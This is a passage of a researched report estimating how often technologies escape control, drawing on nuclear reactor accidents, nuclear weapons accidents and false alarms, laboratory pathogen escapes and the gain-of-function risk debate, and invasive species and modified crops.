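The industry replies that the old record is too pessimistic, because each serious accident changed how people design and run reactors. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) cites examples from an industry executive. The 1957 fire at Windscale in England established the principle of having several barriers against a radioactive release, and after Three Mile Island, plants acquired full-scale simulators of their own control rooms. Fukushima led designers towards cooling systems that work for long periods without mains or generator power.

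Smaller accidents have become rarer per reactor-year, as they should have if these lessons worked. Using Sovacool's list, Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of reported accidents fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. The *Guardian* list, which has only 16 usable events, showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues built a larger database of 174 accidents since 1946 and analysed those that cost at least $20 million. The rate of these costly accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s and dropped sharply after Chernobyl, then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 a year.

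Core melts have become rarer as well. If Fukushima counts once, five of Raju's six accidents happened in roughly the first 5,100 reactor-years, a rate of about 1 in 1,000. Civil reactors have now run for around 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*, so Fukushima is the only one in the 15,000 or so since Greifswald. Splitting the record immediately after an accident makes the later period look safer. Still, if the rate had been constant, there would have been only about a 0.5% chance of at least five of the six accidents falling in the first quarter of the record.

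The reply is partly right, and the average over the whole record probably overstates the present danger. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the later rate is about 1 in 15,000 reactor-years, with an interval from 1 in 590,000 to 1 in 2,700. If it counts as three, the rate is 1 in 5,000 and most of the apparent improvement disappears. The roughly 5,200 reactor-years without a meltdown since Fukushima add little evidence, because even at Rose and Sweeting's rate there would be a 24% chance of seeing none.

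The manufacturers' figures require far more improvement than this. Raju tested whether steady safety improvements could explain the gap between those figures and the accident record. He estimated a probability of about 1 in 100 billion that the current accident rate was as low as the EPR's figure, even when counting Fukushima as one accident. But he assumed that reactors had become at most 50 times safer, while the EPR's figure is more than 500 times lower than the observed rate. That assumption almost rules out the manufacturer's claim before any data are considered. The calculation is good evidence that the average reactor is less safe than the EPR is supposed to be, but weak evidence about the EPR itself.

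Operating experience can't confirm the low melt rates calculated for the new designs either. The first EPRs and AP1000s started up in 2018, and together they have run for fewer than 100 reactor-years. By the rule of three, it would take three million reactor-years without a melt to show with 95% confidence that a design melts less than once in a million reactor-years. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, reports that 415 power reactors are now operating. If all of them were of the new design, reaching that total would take more than 7,000 years. The low figures therefore rest on engineering analysis, and earlier analyses of the same kind missed important causes of failure.

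### How bad the accidents were

Wheatley and colleagues also found that after 1980 the median cost of the accidents they analysed fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the largest accidents became more extreme. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents in the database. This is a heavy tail, in which rare, very large events cause much of the total harm.

The curve that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to the costs has such a heavy tail that its average is infinite, so any estimate of the expected cost depends on an assumed maximum. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the world should expect to lose about $1.5 billion a year. If the worst possible accident is ten times as costly, the figure is $5.5 billion. Their model also gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile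 Island within ten. More than eleven years have passed without an accident as costly as Three Mile Island, but the model gave that outcome a chance of about 45%, so it is hardly evidence against the forecast.

These results give a rough escalation probability for the formula $C = N \times r \times p$. According to the model, about one in 90 accidents that cost more than $20 million becomes as large as Fukushima. But the four largest releases of radiation form a cluster far above the others, which Wheatley and colleagues interpret as a sign that accidents escalate uncontrollably once they pass a threshold, becoming what they call "dragon-kings". If they are right, extrapolating from small accidents will underestimate the worst ones, though the pattern rests on only 15 data points.

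Even the worst reactor accident would fall far short of a global catastrophe. The 1957 government study estimated that 3,400 people would die if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. Reactors have since become larger, but even an accident a thousand times as deadly would kill 3.4 million people, less than 1% of the roughly 800 million who make up a tenth of humanity. Reactors therefore provide good evidence about how often complex safeguards fail, but almost none about how likely a failure is to grow into a catastrophe when a technology can spread or copy itself.

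### Accidents with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons could kill on that scale. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* lists 32 serious accidents, known as "broken arrows", or about one a year. Officially, there have been none since 1980. Broken arrows include the accidental launch, burning, theft or loss of a weapon, and radioactive contamination. Conventional explosives in the weapons went off several times, but there was never even a partial nuclear explosion. Only two accidents, at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, scattered nuclear material widely.

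According to *Broken Arrows*, a page of the online Atomic Archive, six American nuclear weapons have been lost and never recovered. Some lost weapons could not have produced a nuclear explosion, because in early designs crews kept the capsule of nuclear material separate from the bomb. Between 1957 and 1959, American aircraft lost four weapons at sea that had no capsule installed, including one that a bomber damaged in a collision dropped near Savannah, Georgia.

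The figure of 32 depends heavily on definitions. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, note that the official list had 17 accidents in 1968 and 27 in 1977, and that it still omits four accidents during launches of Thor missiles in 1962. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), the journalist Eric Schlosser calls the number arbitrary. He says that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have led to a nuclear explosion, and that the list leaves out more dangerous events. In January 1961, for example, burning fuel engulfed a hydrogen bomb beneath a fighter at an American base in England, and firefighters put out the flames before the bomb's explosives could detonate.

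Schlosser also obtained a military document listing about 1,000 accidents and incidents, many of them trivial, from the ten years up to March 1967. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons had been involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. The American rate during those decades was anywhere from one to a hundred a year, depending on what counts as an escape. Little comparable information exists for other countries' weapons.

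No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If only 16 of the accidents could have caused one, the rule of three allows a probability of up to about 19% per accident. In one worrying case, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and released two hydrogen bombs. One went through every arming step but the last, and a single switch prevented an explosion. Engineers later found that other switches of the same type were defective. But the switch worked, and Schlosser credits the weapons' designers and military discipline, along with luck, for the lack of a nuclear explosion. Newer weapons also have much better safety mechanisms.

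An accidental nuclear explosion could have destroyed a city, but it would probably have caused a global catastrophe only if it had started a war.

### False alarms and inadvertent war

A war can also start by mistake without a weapons accident. In an inadvertent war, leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. This is a borderline case of losing control, because the operators control the weapons but the warning system has failed and nobody intended the war.

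The United States and the Soviet Union both built satellites and radars to detect incoming missiles. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how American officers handled possible attacks in three stages and gives yearly counts for 1977 to 1983, the only period with public data. The totals are as follows.

| Stage | Usual trigger | Number, 1977–83 |
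|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | One type of sensor indicates an attack | 999 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | A second type of sensor seems to confirm it | 6 |
| Missile Attack Conference | Officers judge the threat credible and brief the president | 0 |

Weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape that someone loaded at the wrong time have produced false signs of attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported missile launches, but the alarm went no further than the rough equivalent of the second stage. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached Russia's leaders, who decided not to respond. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which a false alarm led American, Soviet or Russian leaders to consider immediate retaliation.

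Barrett and colleagues calculate a yearly probability of war by multiplying the rate of false alarms by the chance that one reaches the leaders and the chance that they then launch. They do this separately for calm periods and crises, because in a crisis a single unexplained signal may be enough for a serious warning. They assume that crises begin at a rate of zero to 6% a year, most likely 2%, which corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. They run the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values.

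| Assumption | Median yearly probability | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are so wide that, over 50 years, the first would imply a chance of war anywhere from 1% to 97%. As a check, Barrett and colleagues note that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out only yearly probabilities above about 8%. They also mention an earlier estimate by Martin Hellman of about 1% a year for all routes to nuclear war. The agreement between his estimate and theirs gives limited support to either, because they took their figures for the frequency of crises from him.

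The model's weakest input is the chance that leaders who receive a credible warning would launch. Since nobody has ever done so, Barrett and colleagues use a uniform prior, the starting point of Laplace's rule. With the 1995 case as the only trial, that rule gives a one in three chance of a launch next time. This estimate is far too high if leaders would almost never start a nuclear war on a false warning. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably overestimates, but warn that the model also leaves out many ways a war could start. The model uses false-alarm counts that are now more than 40 years old and treats Russia's system as if it behaved like the American one.

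The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check a warning, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) widened the analysis to 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin and collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. It did not calculate a probability, because that would have required too much guesswork about how close each incident came to war. Historians disagree even about the most famous cases. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo for launch, and another officer,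 Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow it. By others, Arkhipov only helped calm an angry captain who was never close to firing. If the first version implies, say, a one in three chance of a launch and the second a one in a thousand chance, the choice between them could affect the estimated probability of war across all the incidents more than dozens of lesser alarms combined.

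## How often have pathogens escaped from laboratories, and what pandemic risk follows?

An escaped pathogen can spread from person to person, unlike the damage from a reactor or a bomb, so one infected laboratory worker could in principle start a pandemic. Since 2000, laboratory workers have caught pathogens in the lab hundreds of times, and very few are known to have infected anyone else. Some scientists suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic and COVID-19 began with research accidents, but neither origin is settled.

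### What the datasets count

No worldwide register of laboratory accidents exists, so researchers compile lists from journals, news reports and official records. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents with pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. The list excludes infections that health workers caught from patients and laboratory infections with less dangerous microbes. It includes deliberate attacks, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, and events in which nobody fell ill, such as the distribution of test samples of H2N2 influenza, the type behind the 1957 pandemic, to about 6,500 laboratories in 2004 and 2005. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) classifies more than 50 of the incidents as accidents.

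Manheim and Lewis regard their list as a lower bound, because workers, institutions and governments all have reasons to keep accidents quiet. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71 incidents. They still conclude from the record that there is "a clear but small risk from laboratory accidents".

In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) counted infected people instead of incidents, which leaves out exposures that infected nobody. They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, in 94 reports. Half of the infections were with one type of *Salmonella*, a cause of food poisoning, and 109 of those came from a single American outbreak among students and laboratory staff. They also list 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories, including three each of anthrax, polio and SARS. North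 America accounts for 79% of the infections, probably because laboratories there report more.

A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections in 250 reports from 2000 to 2024. Research laboratories had 276 of them, with eight deaths, and clinical laboratories had 227, with five deaths. The review covers only three more years than Blacksell and colleagues did, so most of the increase over their count probably comes from a wider search. It still includes only infections that someone reported. Blacksell and colleagues describe a 1951 study that surveyed about 5,000 laboratories directly and found 1,342 infections. Laboratories were less safe then, but asking them directly probably also reveals many infections that are never published.

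A separate paper, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, by Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, lists 70 leaks since 1901, 56 of which infected people in the community. Its totals of 1,152,189 infections and 702,267 deaths are unreliable as they stand. About 700,000 of the deaths come from treating the 1977 influenza as a laboratory leak. The totals would also mean that 61% of infected people died, although the paper describes the 1977 virus as mild. The list also includes manufacturing failures, such as the live virus in the Cutter company's polio vaccine in 1955, and a 2019 leak from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China. The plant had used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas infected more than 10,000 people with *Brucella* bacteria, though nobody is known to have died.

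| Dataset | Period | What it counts | Total | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Lewis | 1975–2016 | Incidents, accidental or deliberate | 71 | Less dangerous microbes, secret accidents |
| Blacksell and colleagues | 2000–2021 | Infected people | 309 | Exposures without infection, unpublished cases |
| Dhawan and colleagues, on infections | 2000–2024 | Infected people | 712 | Unpublished cases |
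| Dhawan and colleagues, on leaks | 1901–2024 | Leaks | 70 | Most infections that stayed inside a laboratory |

### Why laboratory-years are hard to count

None of these lists records how much laboratory work took place, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Laboratories operate at biosafety levels from 1 to 4, and most of the debate about pandemics concerns level 3, which is for microbes that can cause serious disease through the air. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, report that the United States had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008. They estimated that there were several thousand worldwide, but nobody knew the actual number, partly because many hospital laboratories also work at level 3. Level 4 laboratories are easier to count, and Cohen and colleagues give a figure of 51 in 2023.

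The best-known rate comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). American laboratories must report accidents with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most strictly. From 2004 to 2010 they reported 11 infections, four of them at level 3. An average of 292 laboratories held select agents each year, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate of level 3 infections was about 0.2% per laboratory-year. With only four infections, the 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.5%. The rate is probably too low for level 3 laboratories, because the laboratory-years include work at levels 2 and 4. *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (Klotz, 2019) puts level 3 laboratories at about 70% of the total in 2016. If the share was the same earlier, the rate was nearly 0.3%.

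Counting people instead of laboratories makes a much larger difference. About 10,000 people a year had permission to work with select agents, so the four infections come to one per 17,500 person-years. But some of those people rarely entered a laboratory. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded the hours worked in its own level 3 laboratories and had three infections in 634,500 hours. That is about one per 100 years of full-time work, or roughly 165 times the CDC rate per person. Both rates are based on only three or four infections, but the gap is too large for chance alone to explain.

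### Four well-known escapes

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-east China, soon reached the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. It mainly infected people under 21, because many older people had immunity from similar viruses. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, but this one closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950, which suggests that someone had stored it in a freezer. Dhawan and colleagues think the most likely cause was an accident with a live vaccine that researchers had not weakened enough. Scientists were working on such vaccines at the time, and many samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, a typical result of that work.

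Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that an accident had happened. One rival explanation is that the virus lay dormant in an unknown animal. Another is that migrating birds carried it to Siberian lakes, but the samples used to support that idea turned out to be laboratory contamination. Ron Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, argues that nobody knows what happened in 1977 and that the case is poor evidence about modern laboratories, because researchers then used little containment and tested strains on people. If a vaccine trial did spread the virus, no containment failed, though the worldwide spread would still count as loss of control.

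The origin of COVID-19 is more contested. Dhawan and colleagues listed 33 warning signs drawn from seven outbreaks that they attribute to laboratories. Each of those outbreaks had 13 to 19 of the signs, and COVID-19 had 19. This would be good evidence of a laboratory origin only if natural outbreaks usually had far fewer.

In 1978, a year after the last natural case, smallpox escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school and killed one person. The outbreak did not spread widely.

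In April 1979 workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. Anthrax spores drifted over the nearby area for several hours. Soviet reports gave 66 deaths, while witnesses put the number at about 105. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak could not sustain itself.

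SARS can keep spreading from person to person, and six people caught it in laboratories in 2003 and 2004, after the original epidemic had ended. In Singapore, a student was working with samples of West Nile virus that also contained SARS. In Taiwan, an army researcher cleaned up a leaking waste bag in a hurry before flying to a conference. Neither infected anyone else. In Beijing, four people at one institute became infected, including a student who did not work with SARS. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Officials quarantined at least 747 people and stopped the outbreak.

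One of the six infections therefore spread to seven people, and none spread out of control. But with only six cases, the chance that such an infection would spread out of control could have been as high as 39%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

### The share of incidents due to human error

*Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) attributes most incidents in two sets of American laboratory reports to human error. The share was 79% of the 749 incidents reported to the select agent programme between 2009 and 2015, and 67% of the 128 reported to the National Institutes of Health between 2004 and 2017. Most of these errors were needle sticks, spills and dropped containers. In one case, a researcher closed a centrifuge lid on a misplaced wrench, which jumped and knocked a plate of samples onto the bench.

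These percentages are for possible exposures, and the causes of actual infections are less clear. The 128 incidents included 11 infections that laboratories did not detect or report at the time. Klotz traces three to human error, and the causes of the other eight are unknown. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections in their review to procedural errors, but this falls to about 41% when infections with the most common type of *Salmonella* are excluded.

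A percentage of incidents also doesn't measure how many mistakes people make per hour or per procedure. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific found almost no such measurements for biological laboratories, so they had to borrow error rates from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Using such figures, they estimated that a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail.

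Human error matters for predictions because it can release a pathogen despite every mechanical barrier. Klotz describes an American military laboratory that sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years. Better cabinets and air filters would not have prevented this, because the staff believed they had killed the bacteria before shipping them.

### Two estimates from the same data

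The best-known attempt to estimate pandemic risk from these records concerns gain-of-function research, experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. In 2012 Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin published experiments that altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in influenza research. About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS.

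Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause with an illustrative calculation in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied the CDC rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak, a range from influenza models. The result was a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. The higher rate, based on hours worked, gave a chance of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker each year.

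They then estimated the death toll by assuming that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics did, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. In a world of seven billion people, that gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a slip, since the paper's minimum expected toll of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year fits 17 million much better. Many of these pandemics would not be catastrophes, defined as killing a tenth of humanity. That would require a death rate among the infected of at least 26% if 38% of people caught the virus, or 42% if 24% did.

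Fouchier began with the same CDC data and concluded that the risk from his laboratory was negligible. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infections below one per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten to allow for sealed cabinets, extensive training and a rule that staff handle animals in pairs. He then reduced it by 65% for vaccination and by a further 80% for antiviral drugs. Since ten people had access to the laboratory, he estimated less than one infection in a million years.

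Fouchier started from the same 5% to 60% for the chance that an infected worker would pass on the virus. He divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would give off less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine them, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He estimated that a worker's infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

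Lynn Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, later combined inputs from both sides.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Klotz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 0.2%, 0.02% or 0.0001% |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 10% |
| Chance of both per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5,000 |
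| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million to 1.6 billion | No figure; calls the others unrealistic | 140 million |

### What produces the gap

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is about 40 million times Fouchier's, because their infection rate is about 2,000 times as high and their chance of spread is 20,000 times as high. Each of Fouchier's changes contributes as follows.

| Fouchier's change | Factor | Basis |
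|---|---|---|
| Uses a rate per person, for 10 staff instead of the average of 34 | 3.4 | CDC data |
| Counts only viral infections, so fewer than one instead of four | 4 | CDC data |
| Allows for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Allows for vaccination | 2.9 | Clinical studies |
| Allows for antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Clinical studies |
| Assumes infected staff give off less virus | 100 | Assumption informed by clinical studies |
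| Assumes quarantine prevents nearly all contact | 100 | Laboratory policy |
| Assumes the virus spreads less well in people than pandemic influenza | 2 | Assumption |

Leaving out bacteria and counting people instead of laboratories in the CDC data explains only a factor of about 14 in the disagreement. Nearly all the rest comes from safeguards whose effect the CDC data can't show. The largest part concerns what happens after someone is infected, the stage with the fewest past cases. More data on infections in ordinary laboratories would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement.

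In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby also object that Fouchier left bacterial infections out of the count but kept the laboratories that study bacteria in the denominator. They know of no evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents, and viruses had infected laboratory workers in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and Britain. Even if zero were the right count, the rule of three would give an upper limit of three per 70,000 person-years, not one. They also argue that the CDC rate already reflects vaccines and drugs, because many of the laboratories used them, so Fouchier counted part of their benefit twice.

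Fouchier was right that his laboratory was safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk assessment should allow for its precautions. But nobody had measured how much safer it was. Fouchier also noted that a decade of similar experiments on influenza had caused no recorded infections, but this is weak evidence for such a low rate. If five laboratories had worked throughout the decade, then by the rule of three, their record would still be consistent with a rate as high as 6% per laboratory-year, 30 times the rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

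The two factors of 100 are the weakest part of Fouchier's calculation. Lipsitch and Inglesby read the clinical evidence as showing that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory without knowing what it contained, so people elsewhere had no reason to take drugs or go into quarantine.

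Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, the same mistake that made some reactor predictions far too low. Neither quarantine nor prompt treatment can work if nobody notices the infection. If one infection in 100 went unnoticed and was as likely to spread as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, the overall chance of spread would be at least 0.05% to 0.6%, about 200 times Fouchier's figure, however well the safeguards worked in the other 99 cases.

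Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also open to question, because it comes from models and its upper end applies to a virus that spreads between people as well as pandemic influenza does. Nobody knows whether the altered H5N1 would spread that well. Fouchier argued that adapting a virus to an animal often weakens it in humans, as with several vaccine strains. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the ferret experiments were meant to show which viruses might spread between people, and that Fouchier had once called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

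Newer modelling supports a fairly high chance of spread for a virus known to pass easily between people. Cohen and colleagues simulated a laboratory with 20 workers in a community of 1,000 people, with one worker infected by a virus like the original strain of COVID-19. Without routine testing, 42% of the simulations led to at least 50 infections within 100 days. Five tests a week and quick isolation cut this to 12%, a reduction by a factor of 3.5, whereas Fouchier assumed a factor of 100 for quarantine. The comparison is imperfect because Fouchier's staff would enter quarantine after a known exposure, without waiting for a positive test, and because an outbreak of 50 people is not yet a pandemic.

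### From one laboratory to many

Klotz argued that the risk from a single laboratory was the wrong quantity to consider. If each laboratory has a yearly chance $P$ of an infection that reaches the community, the chance of at least one such infection from $n$ laboratories in $y$ years is

$$E = 1 - (1 - P)^{ny}$$

For 30 laboratories over ten years, the chance of at least one such infection is 45% with the CDC rate, 5.8% with a rate ten times lower, and 0.03% with Fouchier's. Klotz then assumed that such an infection would have a 10% chance of starting a pandemic, and that the pandemic would kill 140 million people. Even with Fouchier's rate, the expected toll was 14 deaths per laboratory per year, which Klotz thought no ethics board would accept.

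Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, objected that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did this work, and that 140 million deaths far exceeded the toll of any recorded influenza pandemic. The expected toll per laboratory depends on the chance of spread, not on the number of laboratories. Klotz had accepted Fouchier's infection rate but replaced his figure for spread, about 1 in 100,000, with one 10,000 times higher. With Fouchier's figures for both, the expected toll falls from 14 deaths a year to about one in 700 years. Klotz (2015), in *Combined Public Comments May 2015*, complained that Fouchier had never addressed the calculation of deaths. That is not quite fair, because Fouchier had challenged two of its three inputs. Fouchier conceded that his factor of ten for safety measures needed further analysis and that vaccines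 did not exist for some of the strains under study.

By 2019 Klotz had identified 14 laboratories doing such research. Klotz put the chance of a release from at least one of them within five years at 16%, and the chance that a release would start a pandemic at about 15%. Multiplying the two gives a 2.4% chance of a pandemic from such a release within five years.

The US government had meanwhile commissioned Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explained that the study compared altered strains with natural ones to estimate how much the alterations changed the risk. When the same laboratory handles both strains, an uncertain infection rate largely cancels out, so the comparison avoids much of the dispute over those rates. It can help a funder choose between experiments, but it can't show whether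 the total risk is one pandemic in a thousand years or one in a billion years.

The government had also asked for an estimate of absolute risk. Ritterson and Casagrande say they could not provide one because nobody had collected enough data on accidents and human error. They argue that such data would be fairly cheap to gather and recommend a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, like the one in American aviation.

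Other researchers have nevertheless taken absolute figures from Gryphon's work. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reads the report as implying a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that American research accidentally causes a pandemic. If a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, as the paper assumes, the worldwide chance is 0.008% to 0.4% a year. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse. Its range is much narrower than the gap between Fouchier's estimate and those of his critics, but it is not based on better accident data, which Gryphon's own team had said did not exist.

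## How often have released organisms and computer worms spread beyond control?

Animals, weeds and computer worms can multiply, as escaped pathogens can, so the size of the first release does not limit the eventual harm. If a population doubles every year, a release one-tenth as large takes only about 3.3 years longer to reach the same number. This also makes them difficult to remove once released. If people remove 99.9% of a population of one million, the remaining thousand can restore it in ten years by doubling annually.

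In 1905 five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and their descendants occupied continental Europe in less than three decades. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* treats this case as an exception, because small populations usually die out. Of 1,466 recorded bird introductions worldwide, 744 left no established population. Releasing only a few organisms therefore makes them less likely to establish a population, but does not limit the damage if they do.

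### Introduced species and the tens rule

Under the "tens rule", which ecologists formulated in the 1990s, about 10% of introduced species establish themselves (breed in the wild without help) and about 10% of those become invasive, or 1% of all introduced species. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, combined 102 tests of the rule and found no support for it. On average, about 25% of plants and invertebrates and 50% of vertebrates passed each step. At those rates, about 6% of introduced plants and invertebrates and 25% of introduced vertebrates would become invasive.

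The Cary Institute's *Undesirable Expatriates* reports that the same 25% of bird, mammal and freshwater fish species that people moved between Europe and North America became invasive. "Invasive" here means that a species established itself and spread, whether or not it did harm. These rates are probably somewhat too high, since many failed introductions go unrecorded.

The old rule is more accurate for harm. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), written for the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, reports more than 37,000 established alien species. Studies have found negative effects from more than 3,500 of them, or roughly one in ten. The share ranges from 6% of plants to 22% of invertebrates.

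NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024) summarises a study of more than 12,000 plant species that found a higher figure for plants. On average, 17% to 25% of a region's established alien plants were invasive, with rates as low as 7.2% on some mainlands and as high as 33% on tropical islands. Part of the gap probably arises because Roy and colleagues count each species once for the whole world, while a regional average counts a widespread weed in every region it invades.

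Either figure could rise without any new introductions, because some species begin to spread only long after they arrive. Roy and colleagues put the worldwide cost of invasions at more than $423 billion in 2019. They also report that most attempts to eradicate or contain invaders in the sea and connected waters have failed.

### The Africanized honeybee

In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African queen bees to Brazil, where the government wanted more honey. According to Time's *Danger from the African Queens*, African bees produced 30% more honey than the Italian and German bees kept in Brazil, but they were known to be ferocious. Kerr planned to crossbreed them with European bees to produce a gentler strain. The interview *Warwick Kerr Answers* says that 63 queens reached Brazil alive, though other accounts give 36 or 20.

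Kerr's team kept the colonies near Rio Claro, in the state of São Paulo, in hives fitted with queen excluders, grids that let worker bees through but block the larger queens. According to *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon*, a local beekeeper noticed the excluders in October 1957 and removed them. Twenty-six queens left with small swarms before the breeding programme had produced its gentler bee.

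The escaped bees interbred with European bees, and by about 1965 they were troubling beekeepers in eight Brazilian states. They reached Mexico in 1986 and the United States in 1990. They now range from northern Argentina to the central and southern United States, according to *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico and other regions*. Beekeepers and local agencies tried to preserve the European bees, but African-derived bees now predominate in the American tropics.

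*Clinical complications in envenoming by Apis honeybee stings* reports that Africanized bees sting people four to ten times as often as European bees do, frequently in groups. An early count in Time put the deaths at ten people and hundreds of cattle and horses. Many South American beekeepers had to move their hives to remote places. But the bees also survive better and make more honey in the tropics, and Brazil's honey industry now depends on them. Kerr later said it would have been better if no honeybees of any kind had come to the Americas, because Brazil could have exported the honey of its native stingless bees. One person's mistake removed the only barrier to the bees' escape, and nobody ever regained control, but the harm stayed very far below a catastrophe.

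### Modified crops

Two campaign groups, GeneWatch UK and Greenpeace, keep a register of genetically modified crops and animals found where they should not be. *The GM Contamination Register* (2014) analyses its first 17 years, from 1997 to 2013, and finds 396 incidents in 63 countries. An incident is one modified variety found in one country in one year, so a single mistake can be counted dozens of times. Two varieties of rice account for 128 of the 396 incidents. Only nine incidents involved varieties that no country had authorised for cultivation, and most of those varieties were still experimental.

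Bayer stopped developing one of the two rice varieties in 2001. In 2006 it appeared in the American rice harvest, and by the end of the year inspectors had found it in 28 countries. The last recorded incident was in 2011. Bayer never discovered how the rice had got out. Canadian officials believed in 2001 that they had destroyed all known seed of a modified flax called Triffid, but German inspectors found it in imported Canadian linseed eight years later.

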